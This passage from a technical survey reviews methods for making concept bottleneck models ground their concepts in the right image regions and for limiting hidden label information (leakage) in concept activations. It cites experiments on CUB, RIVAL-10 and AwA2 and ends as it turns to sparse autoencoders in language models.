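Concept accuracy is nearly perfect on all three datasets, yet most of the saliency usually lies outside the part of the image that the concept describes. The exact share inside the part means little, since on CUB the choice of saliency method can triple it for the same network. Small parts also lower this share, because a map spread evenly over the image scores only the part's fraction of the image area.

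Covering part of an image can test whether a concept depends on that part, without using saliency maps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the part that a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured the change in the concept's activation. On CUB, the average change was 0.113 for the described part and 0.107 for an unrelated one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the model still predicted the same tail colour after the tail was blacked out.

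Their second test looks for the worst case. For concept j and image x, it computes

max |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ| over all images x′ that agree with x inside the concept's region.

On synthetic images of squares and triangles, a seven-layer network predicted every concept correctly but had a worst-case change of 1, the largest possible. The shapes varied independently, so no shortcut in the data explains this. When the researchers covered shapes, the same network's activations changed by 0.500 if the relevant shape was hidden and by 0.052 if another was. A network can therefore depend on the right region in ordinary images and still be vulnerable to carefully chosen changes elsewhere. Two general-purpose regularisers, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and training on adversarial images, each failed to bring the worst case below about 0.6 without lowering accuracy.

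The labels partly determine which part of the input a concept is tied to. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained ordinary concept bottleneck models on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept per card. When the combinations of cards varied, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the correct card, without any added penalty. In another version of the data, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn which card each label referred to.

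CUB resembles the second version, because the usual labels give every bird of a species the same concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using a network that computes each concept activation from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch, so that they knew where it came from. With species-level labels, the chosen patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. A bird's head is a good clue to its species, and the species determines every species-level label, so the network used the head to predict wing and tail concepts.

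Small patches alone therefore don't align a concept with its part, and they reduce concept accuracy. It was 95.8% for a comparable network with an ordinary ResNet50 backbone, 90.4% with 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches, which are too small to show many shapes and patterns.

### Penalising the input gradient

The most direct remedy is to tell the network which pixels it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this for ordinary classifiers. A person marks irrelevant pixels in a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

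P = Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd (Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)]²,

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for image n. The derivative measures how much a small change in the pixel would alter the log-probabilities. Ross and colleagues do not also demand large gradients on the relevant pixels, because a confident network can have small gradients everywhere.

Suppose a network with two classes computes the score s = 2h + 3m, where h is a pixel on a yellow head and m is a pixel of marsh, and gives the first class the probability σ(s). If the mask marks m, the penalty is the square of the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to m, which is 3(1 − 2σ(s)). At σ(s) = 0.9 the derivative is −2.4 and the penalty is 5.76, which training can reduce by shrinking the weight of 3. At σ(s) = 0.5, where the network is undecided, the penalty is zero whatever the weight, because one log-probability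 rises as fast as the other falls.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy was 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With the penalty applied using masks over the squares, test accuracy rose to 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits.

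One experiment tested how many masks the method needs. In a set of tiny coloured images, two rules predicted the label equally well, one about the corners and one about the top row. By default, the network always learned the corner rule. With masks over the corners in about 1,000 images (5% of the data), it learned the top-row rule instead. Fifty masks were enough if every training step included some of the masked images.

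If nobody knows which pixels are misleading, one can train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and penalise a second network for using them. On the digits with grey squares, this second network recovered the normal accuracy without any human masks. A person must still decide which of the networks relies on the right pixels. One of the later networks used the squares again in some cases.

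All these experiments penalise the gradient of the label. The same penalty could apply to the derivative of a concept's activation, with a mask over everything except the relevant part of the input. In either case, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, show that the gradients at two nearby points can give completely different descriptions of a function. A network may therefore ignore slight changes to the marsh in every training photograph but respond when a beach replaces it.

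Drawing a mask for each image is tedious. Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024), in *Closing the Loop with Concept Regularization*, replace it with one judgement per concept. Their method, CoRe, first extracts concepts from a trained network, along with a mask m that locates each concept in each image. A person looks at the concepts and rejects those the network should not use. CoRe then retrains the network, or trains a new one, with the penalty

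P = Σ ‖∇ₓg(f(x)) ⊙ m‖ / ‖m‖,

which sums over the rejected concepts. The function g condenses the differences between the class scores into one number, and ⊙ keeps the gradient only where the mask is non-zero. Dividing by ‖m‖ prevents large regions from counting more just because they have more pixels.

Posada-Moreno and Trimpe tried this on photographs of metal castings, where small holes are the real defect. They added a red mark as a misleading clue. The original network's importance scores were 0.81 for the holes, 0.44 for the mark and 1.00 for the halo around it. Adjusting only the final classification layers changed them to 1.00, 0.04 and 0.00. In a new network trained from scratch, the halo still scored 0.51. These are the best results from several learning rates and penalty strengths, and they report no accuracy figures. The importance scores measure the network's sensitivity to each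 concept, which is close to what the penalty reduces, so a test on castings without the mark would be more convincing.

### Prototypes that match patches

Other methods need no masks. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing patches of its feature map with learned prototypes. Each prototype belongs to one class. The training loss is L_task + λ₁L_clst + λ₂L_sep, and *This looks more like that* (2021) writes out the two added terms:

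- the cluster cost, L_clst, is the squared distance ‖z − p‖² between the closest patch z and prototype p of the image's own class, averaged over the images;
- the separation cost, L_sep, is minus the same average for the prototypes of all other classes.

Suppose that, in a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, the best match to any blackbird prototype has a squared distance of 0.5, and the best match to any other class's prototype has a squared distance of 2. The cluster cost is then 0.5 and the separation cost is −2. If a yellow warbler prototype comes to represent a yellow head, it may match the blackbird's head at a squared distance of 0.1, which raises the separation cost to −0.1. Training therefore discourages prototypes of features that several classes share, even when the shared feature is real. A distinctness penalty would instead compare the prototypes with one another.

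ProtoPNet's training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so that a user can see what the prototype represents. The third refits the last layer. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CUB, ProtoPNet was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than a plain network.

Neither cost specifies which part of the image a prototype should match. If every blackbird in the training set stands in a marsh, a patch of reeds satisfies the cluster cost as well as the bird's head does. A patch of the feature map is also not the same as a patch of the photograph, because each cell in a deep layer can contain information from most of the image.

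Later prototype networks mostly kept the two penalties and changed other parts of the design. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) applies them separately to several layers of prototypes. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) separates classification from explanation. The network can use features from the whole image to classify it, and a separate decoder searches for the region the decision is based on. ProtoCBM, a more recent design, uses prototype matches to predict annotated concepts instead of classes.

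### One filter for one part

A convolutional filter produces a map of where it responds in an image. In an ordinary network, one filter may respond to a head, a wheel and a patch of grass. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) adds a loss to each filter in a high layer to train the filter to respond to a single part of an object, without using part annotations.

The method compares the filter's map x with a set of templates T. Each positive template has one peak, at a different location, and falls off around it. One negative template is low everywhere and represents images from categories the filter should ignore. The loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

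L_filter = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x|T) log[p(x|T)/p(x)].

The penalty is low when each feature map clearly fits one template, so that the filter either responds in one compact spot or is inactive. A map with two separate peaks, or with weak activity all over, fits no template well. During the forward pass, the network also applies a mask to each map, which *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) describes as specific to each filter and image.

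In published visualisations of networks that recognise a single category, filters trained with this loss mainly respond to one part, while ordinary filters often have no clear meaning. The method does not suit textures, or parts that several categories share, and the 2017 paper leaves both to future work. The loss also constrains only the shape of a filter's response, so a compact peak may fall on the same piece of background in every image.

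### SL-CBM: an entropy penalty on concept maps

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to annotated concepts. Its network starts from a pre-trained image encoder, by default CLIP's, and adds a layer that computes a map for each concept. A second branch compares a summary of the whole image with each concept. A cross-attention module combines the maps and comparisons into concept activations, and a linear classifier predicts the label from those activations. The classifier's weights also combine the concept maps into one map for each class.

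The loss has four terms:

L = L_task + 10,000 L_concept + λₑL_entropy + λ_cL_contrast.

L_concept measures the mismatch between the activations and the concept annotations. For the entropy loss, let q_k(r) be the share of concept k at location r, after a softmax over the concepts. Then

L_entropy = −Σᵣ Σₖ q_k(r) log q_k(r).

A location shared equally by 18 concepts adds log 18 = 2.89 to the penalty. One shared equally by two concepts adds 0.69, and one assigned entirely to a single concept adds 0. The penalty therefore favours assigning each location to a single concept, but it doesn't determine which. It would also be zero if the same concept were assigned to every location in the image, so the concept annotations have to prevent this.

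The contrastive loss has nearly the same form as the one Sinha and colleagues use, but it pulls together the concept activations of different images of the same class instead of altered copies of one image. Zhang and colleagues call this loss optional and set its strength to 0 by default, so their main results do not depend on it.

SL-CBM was tested on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. The photographs are labelled for 18 attributes, and the region that shows each attribute is outlined. SL-CBM is trained with the attribute labels but not the outlines. The table compares it with a post-hoc concept bottleneck and with CSS, an earlier model based on CLIP. All three use the same type of backbone.

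| Model | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | Overlap (IoU) | Compact overlap (C-IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 90.2 | 40.0 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| CSS | 98.7 | 85.7 | 17.1 | 39.3 |
| SL-CBM | 99.1 | 90.2 | 16.2 | 44.6 |

SL-CBM has the highest task and concept accuracy, but the evidence on localisation is mixed. SL-CBM is slightly worse than CSS on the IoU, which divides the area of overlap between the map and the outline by the area of their union. It leads only on the C-IoU, which Zhang and colleagues introduce and which divides the overlap by the area of the map alone. A map that highlights a tenth of a wing and nothing else has a C-IoU of 100% but an IoU of 10%, so the new measure favours small maps. The comparison also mixes two kinds of map, since SL-CBM produces its own and the other models' maps come from Grad-CAM.

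Zhang and colleagues varied λₑ from 0 to 10 on RIVAL-10, with and without the contrastive loss. Weighing all the measures together, they found that 5 worked best. Much larger values made the maps so sparse that the network could not learn properly, and performance fell sharply. Adding the contrastive loss made task accuracy and overlap less stable from one setting to the next. The value of 5 is specific to this network, and they lowered it to 1 for a smaller ResNet18 backbone.

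On CUB with that backbone, SL-CBM had a task accuracy of 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for the post-hoc bottleneck and 51.2% for CSS. When Zhang and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones, SL-CBM made fewer errors, while the other two models made more. They attribute SL-CBM's improvement to better localisation, but its concept accuracy was also 14 points higher than the post-hoc bottleneck's and 24 points higher than CSS's, which could explain at least part of the improvement.

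### Region labels in the loss

In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) independently test SL-CBM and ProtoCBM and introduce their own method, EA-CBM. EA-CBM gives each concept a map e with one value per location and averages the map to get the concept activation, without a second branch. Some training images come with outlines of the concepts they show, and three penalties use these outlines.

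The first penalty compares the average features inside an outline with every concept's filter, and is low when the outlined concept's filter matches best. It stops the filter for "wing" from matching the head.

The second acts on the map:

P_ground = ½[average inside of log(1 + exp(−e/0.2)) + average outside of log(1 + exp(e/0.2))].

A map that is 0 everywhere has a penalty of 0.69, while one with 0.4 inside the outline and −0.4 outside has a penalty of 0.13. The averages inside and outside the outline have equal weight, so a small beak counts as much as the large background around it.

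The third penalty uses altered copies of the image. One copy has the concept's region blurred and distorted, and the others have unrelated parts of similar size altered in the same way. The penalty is low when the activation falls clearly on the first copy and barely changes on the others.

Yan and colleagues measured localisation by placing a 90 × 90-pixel window around the highest point of a concept's saliency map and checking whether the window touched the correct region. The table gives the localisation score and task accuracy as percentages. The row without region penalties comes from a single run.

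| Network | Pascal-Part accuracy | Pascal-Part localisation | CUB accuracy | CUB localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 95.0 | – | 84.4 | – |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 93.0 | 55.7 | 79.7 | 56.2 |
| ProtoCBM | 96.5 | 36.0 | 85.6 | 27.6 |
| SL-CBM | 95.3 | 42.9 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| EA-CBM without region penalties | 96.7 | 35.6 | 86.2 | 17.8 |
| EA-CBM | 96.5 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 98.4 |

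On all six datasets with region labels, ProtoCBM and SL-CBM localised concepts less well than an ordinary bottleneck trained in two steps, so prototypes and concept maps do not ensure input alignment by themselves. Removing all three region penalties from EA-CBM lowered its localisation score by 35 to 81 points, which shows that the penalties do improve alignment. Task accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points on five datasets and fell by 1.6 points on the sixth.

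The test favours EA-CBM because most of its competitors never saw an outline in training and because the window is lenient, covering about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image. On photographs of faces, even a model trained without any concept labels scored 91.3%.

### What a sharp map leaves open

A sharp saliency map shows where in the network's features a concept's response is concentrated, but the activation may not depend on what the photograph shows at that location. In a deep network, the features at the location of a bird's beak can carry information about the whole bird, so the activation may reflect the species even when the map peaks on the beak. SL-CBM's activations also depend on a summary of the entire image, which its maps do not show.

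*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) treats overlap with an annotated region as evidence about the explanation, and tests the model itself by deleting the region. EA-CBM's results show that activations can depend on the marked region to different degrees even when localisation scores are similar. Removing its penalty on altered images changed the localisation scores by about one point at most on every dataset. But when Yan and colleagues removed a concept's region from the test images, using a different procedure from the one in training, activation fell by an average of 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations without the penalty and 0.20 to 3.26 with it, depending on the dataset.

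Saralajew and colleagues found an extreme case in a concept embedding model, which stores a vector for each concept in addition to its activation. Blurring the part that a concept describes lowered the concept's activation by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user watching the activations would hardly have noticed that the part was missing. A random blur had half that effect. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

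Deletion also has a weakness. A black or blurred patch makes a photograph unlike anything in ordinary training data, and that alone may change the activation. The masking tests of Raman and colleagues and EA-CBM's third penalty both reduce this problem by comparing the effect with that of deleting an equally large patch elsewhere.

### Who marks the regions

The methods differ mainly in how much work people must do to identify which part of the input shows a concept. ProtoPNet and the filter loss need only class labels, and SL-CBM needs concept labels, but none of the three can distinguish a concept from a background that always appears with it, such as a beak from the beach behind it. CoRe requires one judgement per concept and relies on the extraction method to find the right pixels. LCRReg, the method for retinal images, avoids the need for outlines in the main training set by pasting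 known lesions into a small set of examples. For text, ConRAT uses masks to select the words for each concept without human outlines.

Outlines drawn by people cost more, especially where the task requires expertise. Two board-certified radiologists drew the reference regions for the chest X-rays that Furby and colleagues used. Even the best-localised concepts had just under 40% of their positive relevance inside those regions, because the outlines were used only for evaluation and not in the loss.

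Outlining concepts in a small number of images may be enough to localise them. When Yan and colleagues trained EA-CBM with concept labels and outlines for only 5% of the training images, it localised concepts better than every competing method on all six datasets, by 3 to 29 points. Its task accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version.

The labels must also match the individual image. Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. Often the labelled part is hidden, so there is no correct region to mark. The individual annotations also contain errors, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and sometimes recorded the colour of a tail that was outside the frame.

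## How are concepts stopped from carrying hidden label information?

A concept activation can be correct and still carry information about the label beyond the concept itself. Suppose a network gives "has wings" an activation of 0.91 for every yellow warbler and 0.97 for every Brewer's blackbird. Both activations are correct, since both birds have wings, and rounding them to 1 would remove the difference between the species. But the classifier receives the unrounded values. If it computes the score 50(t − 0.94) from the activation t and predicts "blackbird" when the score is positive and "warbler" otherwise, it classifies every one of these birds correctly.

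This is leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the true value of the concept, ĉ its activation and H the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird has wings leaves one bit of uncertainty about its species. Knowing the activation leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

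Training on labels and concepts together encourages concepts to carry hidden label information. For example, a network can separate two species of winged bird by giving the wing concept an activation of 0.91 for one and 0.97 for the other. The concept loss is 0.09 at 0.91 and 0.03 at 0.97, a difference of only 0.06, while telling the species apart can lower the label loss by up to 0.69. Task accuracy therefore rises, and concept accuracy doesn't change.

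Rounding every activation to 0 or 1 prevents this form of leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that rounded concepts also leak, though less. With CUB's species-level labels, for example, a network can recognise the species in some other way and output that species' usual attributes. To estimate how accurately visible attributes alone can identify species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotations of individual photographs. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas concept bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. But when the researchers restricted a network to small image patches, the accuracy with which they could predict species from its concept activations fell from 72% to 43%, close to the 37.5% achieved from the annotations.

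### Corrections by hand

Leakage matters most when a person intervenes on a concept by overwriting its activation with the true value. Suppose a user sees a yellow warbler's wings and correctly sets "has wings" to 1. The score rises from −1.5 to 3, and the prediction changes from warbler, which was right, to blackbird.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) tests for leakage by giving the true concepts to the model's own classifier and subtracting its accuracy from that of a classifier trained on the true concepts. If these accuracies are 65% and 80%, leakage has lowered accuracy by 15 points. A large gap always indicates leakage, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

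Another test, used in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the network. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so a network that still classifies well must be using other information. In the paper's leakage tests, a label-free bottleneck, which gets its concepts from a pre-trained model instead of annotators, leaked strongly through its continuous activations.

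### The information-bottleneck penalty

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage by limiting how much the concepts reveal about the image. Let X be the image, Z the features from which the network computes the concepts, C the concept activations and Y the label. The mutual information I(A;B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Training should maximise

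I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − βI(X;C).

The first two terms keep the concepts informative about the features and the label. The last term limits what the concepts retain from the image, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

As written, this objective doesn't discourage the leak in the warbler example. The extra bit about the species raises all three information terms by one, for a net gain of 2 − β. The penalty discourages details that don't help predict the label, such as the colour of the sky. Only the concept annotations can discourage the species bit, and they enter when the objective is made computable.

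To do this, Galliamov and colleagues write each mutual information as a difference of entropies, for example I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C). The objective becomes

H(Y) + (1 − β)H(C) − H(Y|C) − H(C|Z) + βH(C|X).

H(Y) depends only on the data. The cross-entropy of a predictor is never smaller than the conditional entropy it approximates, so the label loss L_Y can replace H(Y|C) and the concept loss L_C can replace H(C|Z). The concepts depend on the image only through Z, so H(C|X) is at least as large as H(C|Z). Combining these bounds gives the first estimator, IB_B, which minimises

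L_Y + (1 − β)(L_C − H(C)).

The second estimator, IB_E, treats H(C) as a constant and keeps the information term:

L_Y + L_C + βI(X;C).

IB_B and IB_E both need a concept layer with random noise. For each concept, the network predicts the mean and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution and draws a logit from it. A sigmoid then turns the logit into an activation. IB_B estimates H(C) as the sum of log σ over the concepts, so its loss falls as the noise grows. IB_E compares how probable the drawn concepts are for their own image with how probable they are for a random batch of images. If every image gave the same distribution, the estimated information would be zero.

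Noise can hide small differences between activations while leaving large ones detectable. Suppose the warbler has an activation of 0.91 and another species has 0.97, which give logits of 2.31 and 3.48. With noise of σ = 2 added to the logits, the best guess about which of the two species produced a logit is right only 61% of the time. A wingless animal with an activation of 0.03 has a logit of −3.48, and a classifier could still distinguish it from the warbler 93% of the time.

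In IB_B, however, a larger β weakens both the reward for noise and the concept loss, and at β = 1 only the label loss remains. The entropy term also made training unstable. Stopping that term from adjusting the image encoder raised task accuracy on CUB from 60.8% to 72.6%.

The table gives results, in per cent, for an ordinary bottleneck trained jointly on concepts and labels. The aPY dataset contains photographs of 32 kinds of object. The oracle impurity score (OIS) measures how much a concept's activation and its true value differ in how well they predict the other concepts. The niche impurity score (NIS) measures how well a concept can be predicted from the activations that should be unrelated to it, and a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

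| Dataset and penalty | Task accuracy | Concept accuracy | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, none | 70.8 | 95.6 | 4.7 | 66.3 |
| CUB, IB_B | 72.7 | 96.1 | 2.0 | 62.3 |
| CUB, IB_E | 72.6 | 95.8 | 2.0 | 62.3 |
| AwA2, none | 87.6 | 97.9 | 3.0 | 64.4 |
| AwA2, IB_B | 87.8 | 97.8 | 2.6 | 61.6 |
| AwA2, IB_E | 87.4 | 98.0 | – | – |
| aPY, none | 79.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 | 64.4 |
| aPY, IB_B | 85.0 | 96.6 | 2.6 | 61.6 |
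| aPY, IB_E | 86.0 | 96.8 | – | – |

Galliamov and colleagues also applied the penalties to six other bottleneck designs. On CUB, task accuracy rose in every case, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. On AwA2, IB_B lowered task accuracy in four of the seven designs and slightly lowered concept accuracy in all seven.

The impurity scores fell almost everywhere, but they measure how much an activation reveals about other concepts, not about the label. Some of the scores also look like mistakes, because two of the unpenalised designs have identical scores on CUB and AwA2, down to the second decimal of the standard deviations.

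It is also uncertain whether compression caused the improvement. The penalty is supposed to limit I(X;C), but the estimated I(X;C) rose when the penalty was added to the ordinary jointly trained bottleneck. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the unpenalised network had compressed too much and discarded useful features. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 changed task accuracy on CUB by less than one point, with no trend. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noisy layer it requires, and the noise alone could make small differences between activations unreliable.

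The intervention results are more directly relevant. Averaged over the number of concept groups corrected, accuracy on CUB was 54.4% without a penalty, 65.6% with IB_B and 64.6% with IB_E. On AwA2, it rose from 84.8% to about 92% with a penalty. However, the CUB averages are all below the accuracies in the table, which involve no corrections. That is hard to reconcile with the steady rise in accuracy that Galliamov and colleagues report for the penalised models as more concepts are corrected.

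### Penalising the leakage itself

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise label information directly. Their model, f-CBM, classifies items that combine an image and a text, such as news articles with photographs. For each concept i, the leakage loss is

L_leak = [(I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]².

In the warbler example, the true concept carries no information about the species and the activation carries one bit, so the loss is (1 − 0)²/1² = 1. Because the difference is squared, the loss also grows when an activation carries less label information than the true concept. To get gradients, the method estimates the distribution of each concept's activations with a smooth curve, once for all examples and once for each class. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training so the network can learn the concepts first.

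f-CBM also replaces the linear classifier with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN. This layer learns a curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the results. A linear classifier can't represent a concept whose influence levels off, for instance, so training may distort the activation to compensate. A more flexible classifier removes that incentive.

An ablation on news articles in four categories tested both changes.

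| Change | Concept error | Task leakage | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier to KAN | 0.220 to 0.107 | 0.208 to 0.145 | differs by 0.07 points |
| Adding the leakage loss | 0.170 to 0.158 | 0.279 to 0.075 | 98.18 to 97.97 |

The halving of concept error therefore comes from the new classifier. The leakage loss hardly changes concept error, but it cuts task leakage by 73% and lowers accuracy by 0.21 percentage points. Accuracy fell more when Moreau and colleagues added both changes to a bottleneck whose two steps were trained independently: by 2.0% on the news articles and 2.7% on a text dataset.

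A low leakage score can be misleading, particularly when training has minimised the same quantity. The score measures one concept at a time, and small leaks can add up. f-CBM scored 0.005 on the news articles, but its 195 concepts could together convey 0.98 of the label's entropy if each leaked different information. A model can also score low by bypassing its concepts. One model tested in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the label from the image instead.

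Moreau and colleagues therefore also tested interventions. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy consistently improved as they replaced more activations with the reference values. A competing model, CT-CBM, became less accurate. It uses a side channel during training to absorb information that the concepts miss, then removes the channel.

### The case for keeping some leakage

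Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal, because real concept sets are almost always incomplete. If nobody has annotated "scales", a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles however well it predicts the other concepts. The classifier can then get the missing label information from the image only through leakage.

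To measure how much this helps, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. An independently trained bottleneck, whose classifier learns from the true concepts, reached a task accuracy of 47.6%. A hybrid bottleneck, which adds 500 unlabelled activations to the 22 concepts, reached 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 93.9% and 93.7%.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the bottleneck that a correction leaves alone.

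- Sufficiency, I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C), means that R contains all the label information in the image that the concepts miss.
- Localisation means that the part a user overwrites contains what its concept contributes to the label, so that this information isn't spread over the rest of the bottleneck.

The warbler example fails because the species information is in the number that the user overwrites. In the hybrid model, that information can be in the 500 other activations, where it remains after a correction.

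A separate place for the extra information isn't enough, because the classifier may rely on it and ignore the concepts. With ordinary training on the 22 concepts, the large hybrid model gained nothing from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore adds an intervention loss, L_int, which is the label loss after every concept activation has its true value. For an ideal classifier, this loss equals

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

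H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so lowering L_int increases I(Y;R|C), which is sufficiency. The loss does not enforce localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to emerge because using the supplied true value is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. An experiment supports this: a network without any concept loss received true concept values in 22 arbitrary neurons during training, and those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUROC of 80.8%.

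With L_int, the hybrid model responded well to corrections, and its classifier used the concepts much as the independent model's did. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.31 on average. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid model without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

The remedy depends on the model's design. On a version of AwA2 with only nine concepts, L_int made jointly trained bottlenecks more accurate than independent ones before any concepts were corrected. But the joint models have no separate activations for the extra information, so correcting concepts overwrote it and lowered their accuracy.

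### Objections to benign leakage

Critics of leakage object that it makes explanations incomplete. Moreau and colleagues criticise side channels because part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that an incomplete concept set limits the explanations of every model, leaky or not. But even with an incomplete concept set, a strict bottleneck's prediction still follows entirely from the concept values a user can see, though it may be wrong more often. In the hybrid model, the 500 unnamed activations can change the answer without any visible sign. A model can also respond well to corrections and still leak, so good results after corrections don't settle the objection.

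A second objection is that correcting a concept can increase the model's error. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee safe corrections. The increase in expected squared error can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount. The classifier has learned to combine the network's predicted concepts, including their mistakes, with the residual activations. A correction changes the concept but not the residual, and the classifier may handle the new combination badly.

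Users also rarely correct every concept, since a model may have hundreds. Suppose the average label loss is 0.5 without corrections, 0.8 after one correction and 0.3 after all corrections. L_int depends only on the final 0.3, so it doesn't penalise the increase to 0.8. Verghese and colleagues found that L_int reduced harm when they corrected all the concepts, but not reliably when they corrected only some.

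Verghese and colleagues propose a further penalty, L_mono, which grows whenever one more correction increases the label loss. Combined with L_int, it made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and less harmful while preserving task and concept accuracy. They accept leakage in models with incomplete concepts, but require more evidence that it is harmless than Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions provide.

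### Wrong concepts without leakage

Preventing leakage doesn't ensure that a concept matches its name. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study post-hoc bottlenecks, whose concepts are linear projections of a fixed network's features. They call a projection faithful if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the task's images.

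Task accuracy is a poor test of whether concepts carry hidden label information, as Tapli and colleagues found with random concept lists. On CIFAR-100, random projections gave nearly as high an accuracy as the same number of named concepts. If the features occupy only m dimensions, m or more random projections almost certainly preserve them completely, and a linear classifier can undo the projection.

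Schmalwasser and colleagues measured faithfulness directly, using synthetic images of shapes with known colours and textures. They compared the usual learned classifier with a fixed one that uses the correct rule for mapping true concepts to the 36 classes.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Learned classifier | Fixed correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
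| True labels, visually different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier compensates for almost any fault in the concepts, so its accuracy doesn't reveal them. One cause of these faults is a difference between the images used to learn the concepts and those used in the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that this difference can be estimated without concept labels for the task, by training a separate classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it did so, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

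The other cause is systematic labelling error. If c̃ is the supplied label, c* the true one and f(x) the network's features, training still finds the right projection when the average of (c̃ − c*)f(x) is zero for every feature. Random errors approximately satisfy this condition, which is why a 25% rate of random errors did little harm. A labelling model that marks "boat" wherever it detects water violates the condition, because its errors follow a feature of the image. Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for what a text describes, was trained on natural photographs and often missed the synthetic shapes' attributes.

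Leakage and unfaithfulness can each occur without the other. The projection in the table's first row was perfectly accurate, but its learned classifier still used leaked information. The fixed rule has no leakage by definition, even when the concepts are wrong. The leakage loss of Moreau and colleagues can't detect systematic labelling errors, because it compares each activation with a concept label that comes from pre-trained image and text encoders.

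## Do concept penalties work inside language models?

The classifiers discussed so far choose from a fixed list of labels and need at most a few hundred concepts. A large language model predicts the next word of almost any text, so researchers expect it to use many thousands of concepts and can't list them in advance. They look for these concepts mainly with sparse autoencoders, which they train on the model's internal outputs without changing the model.

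### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a layer of the language model outputs a vector x. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, x has more than 2,000 numbers. Reading them one at a time reveals little, because the layer probably represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so each number contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

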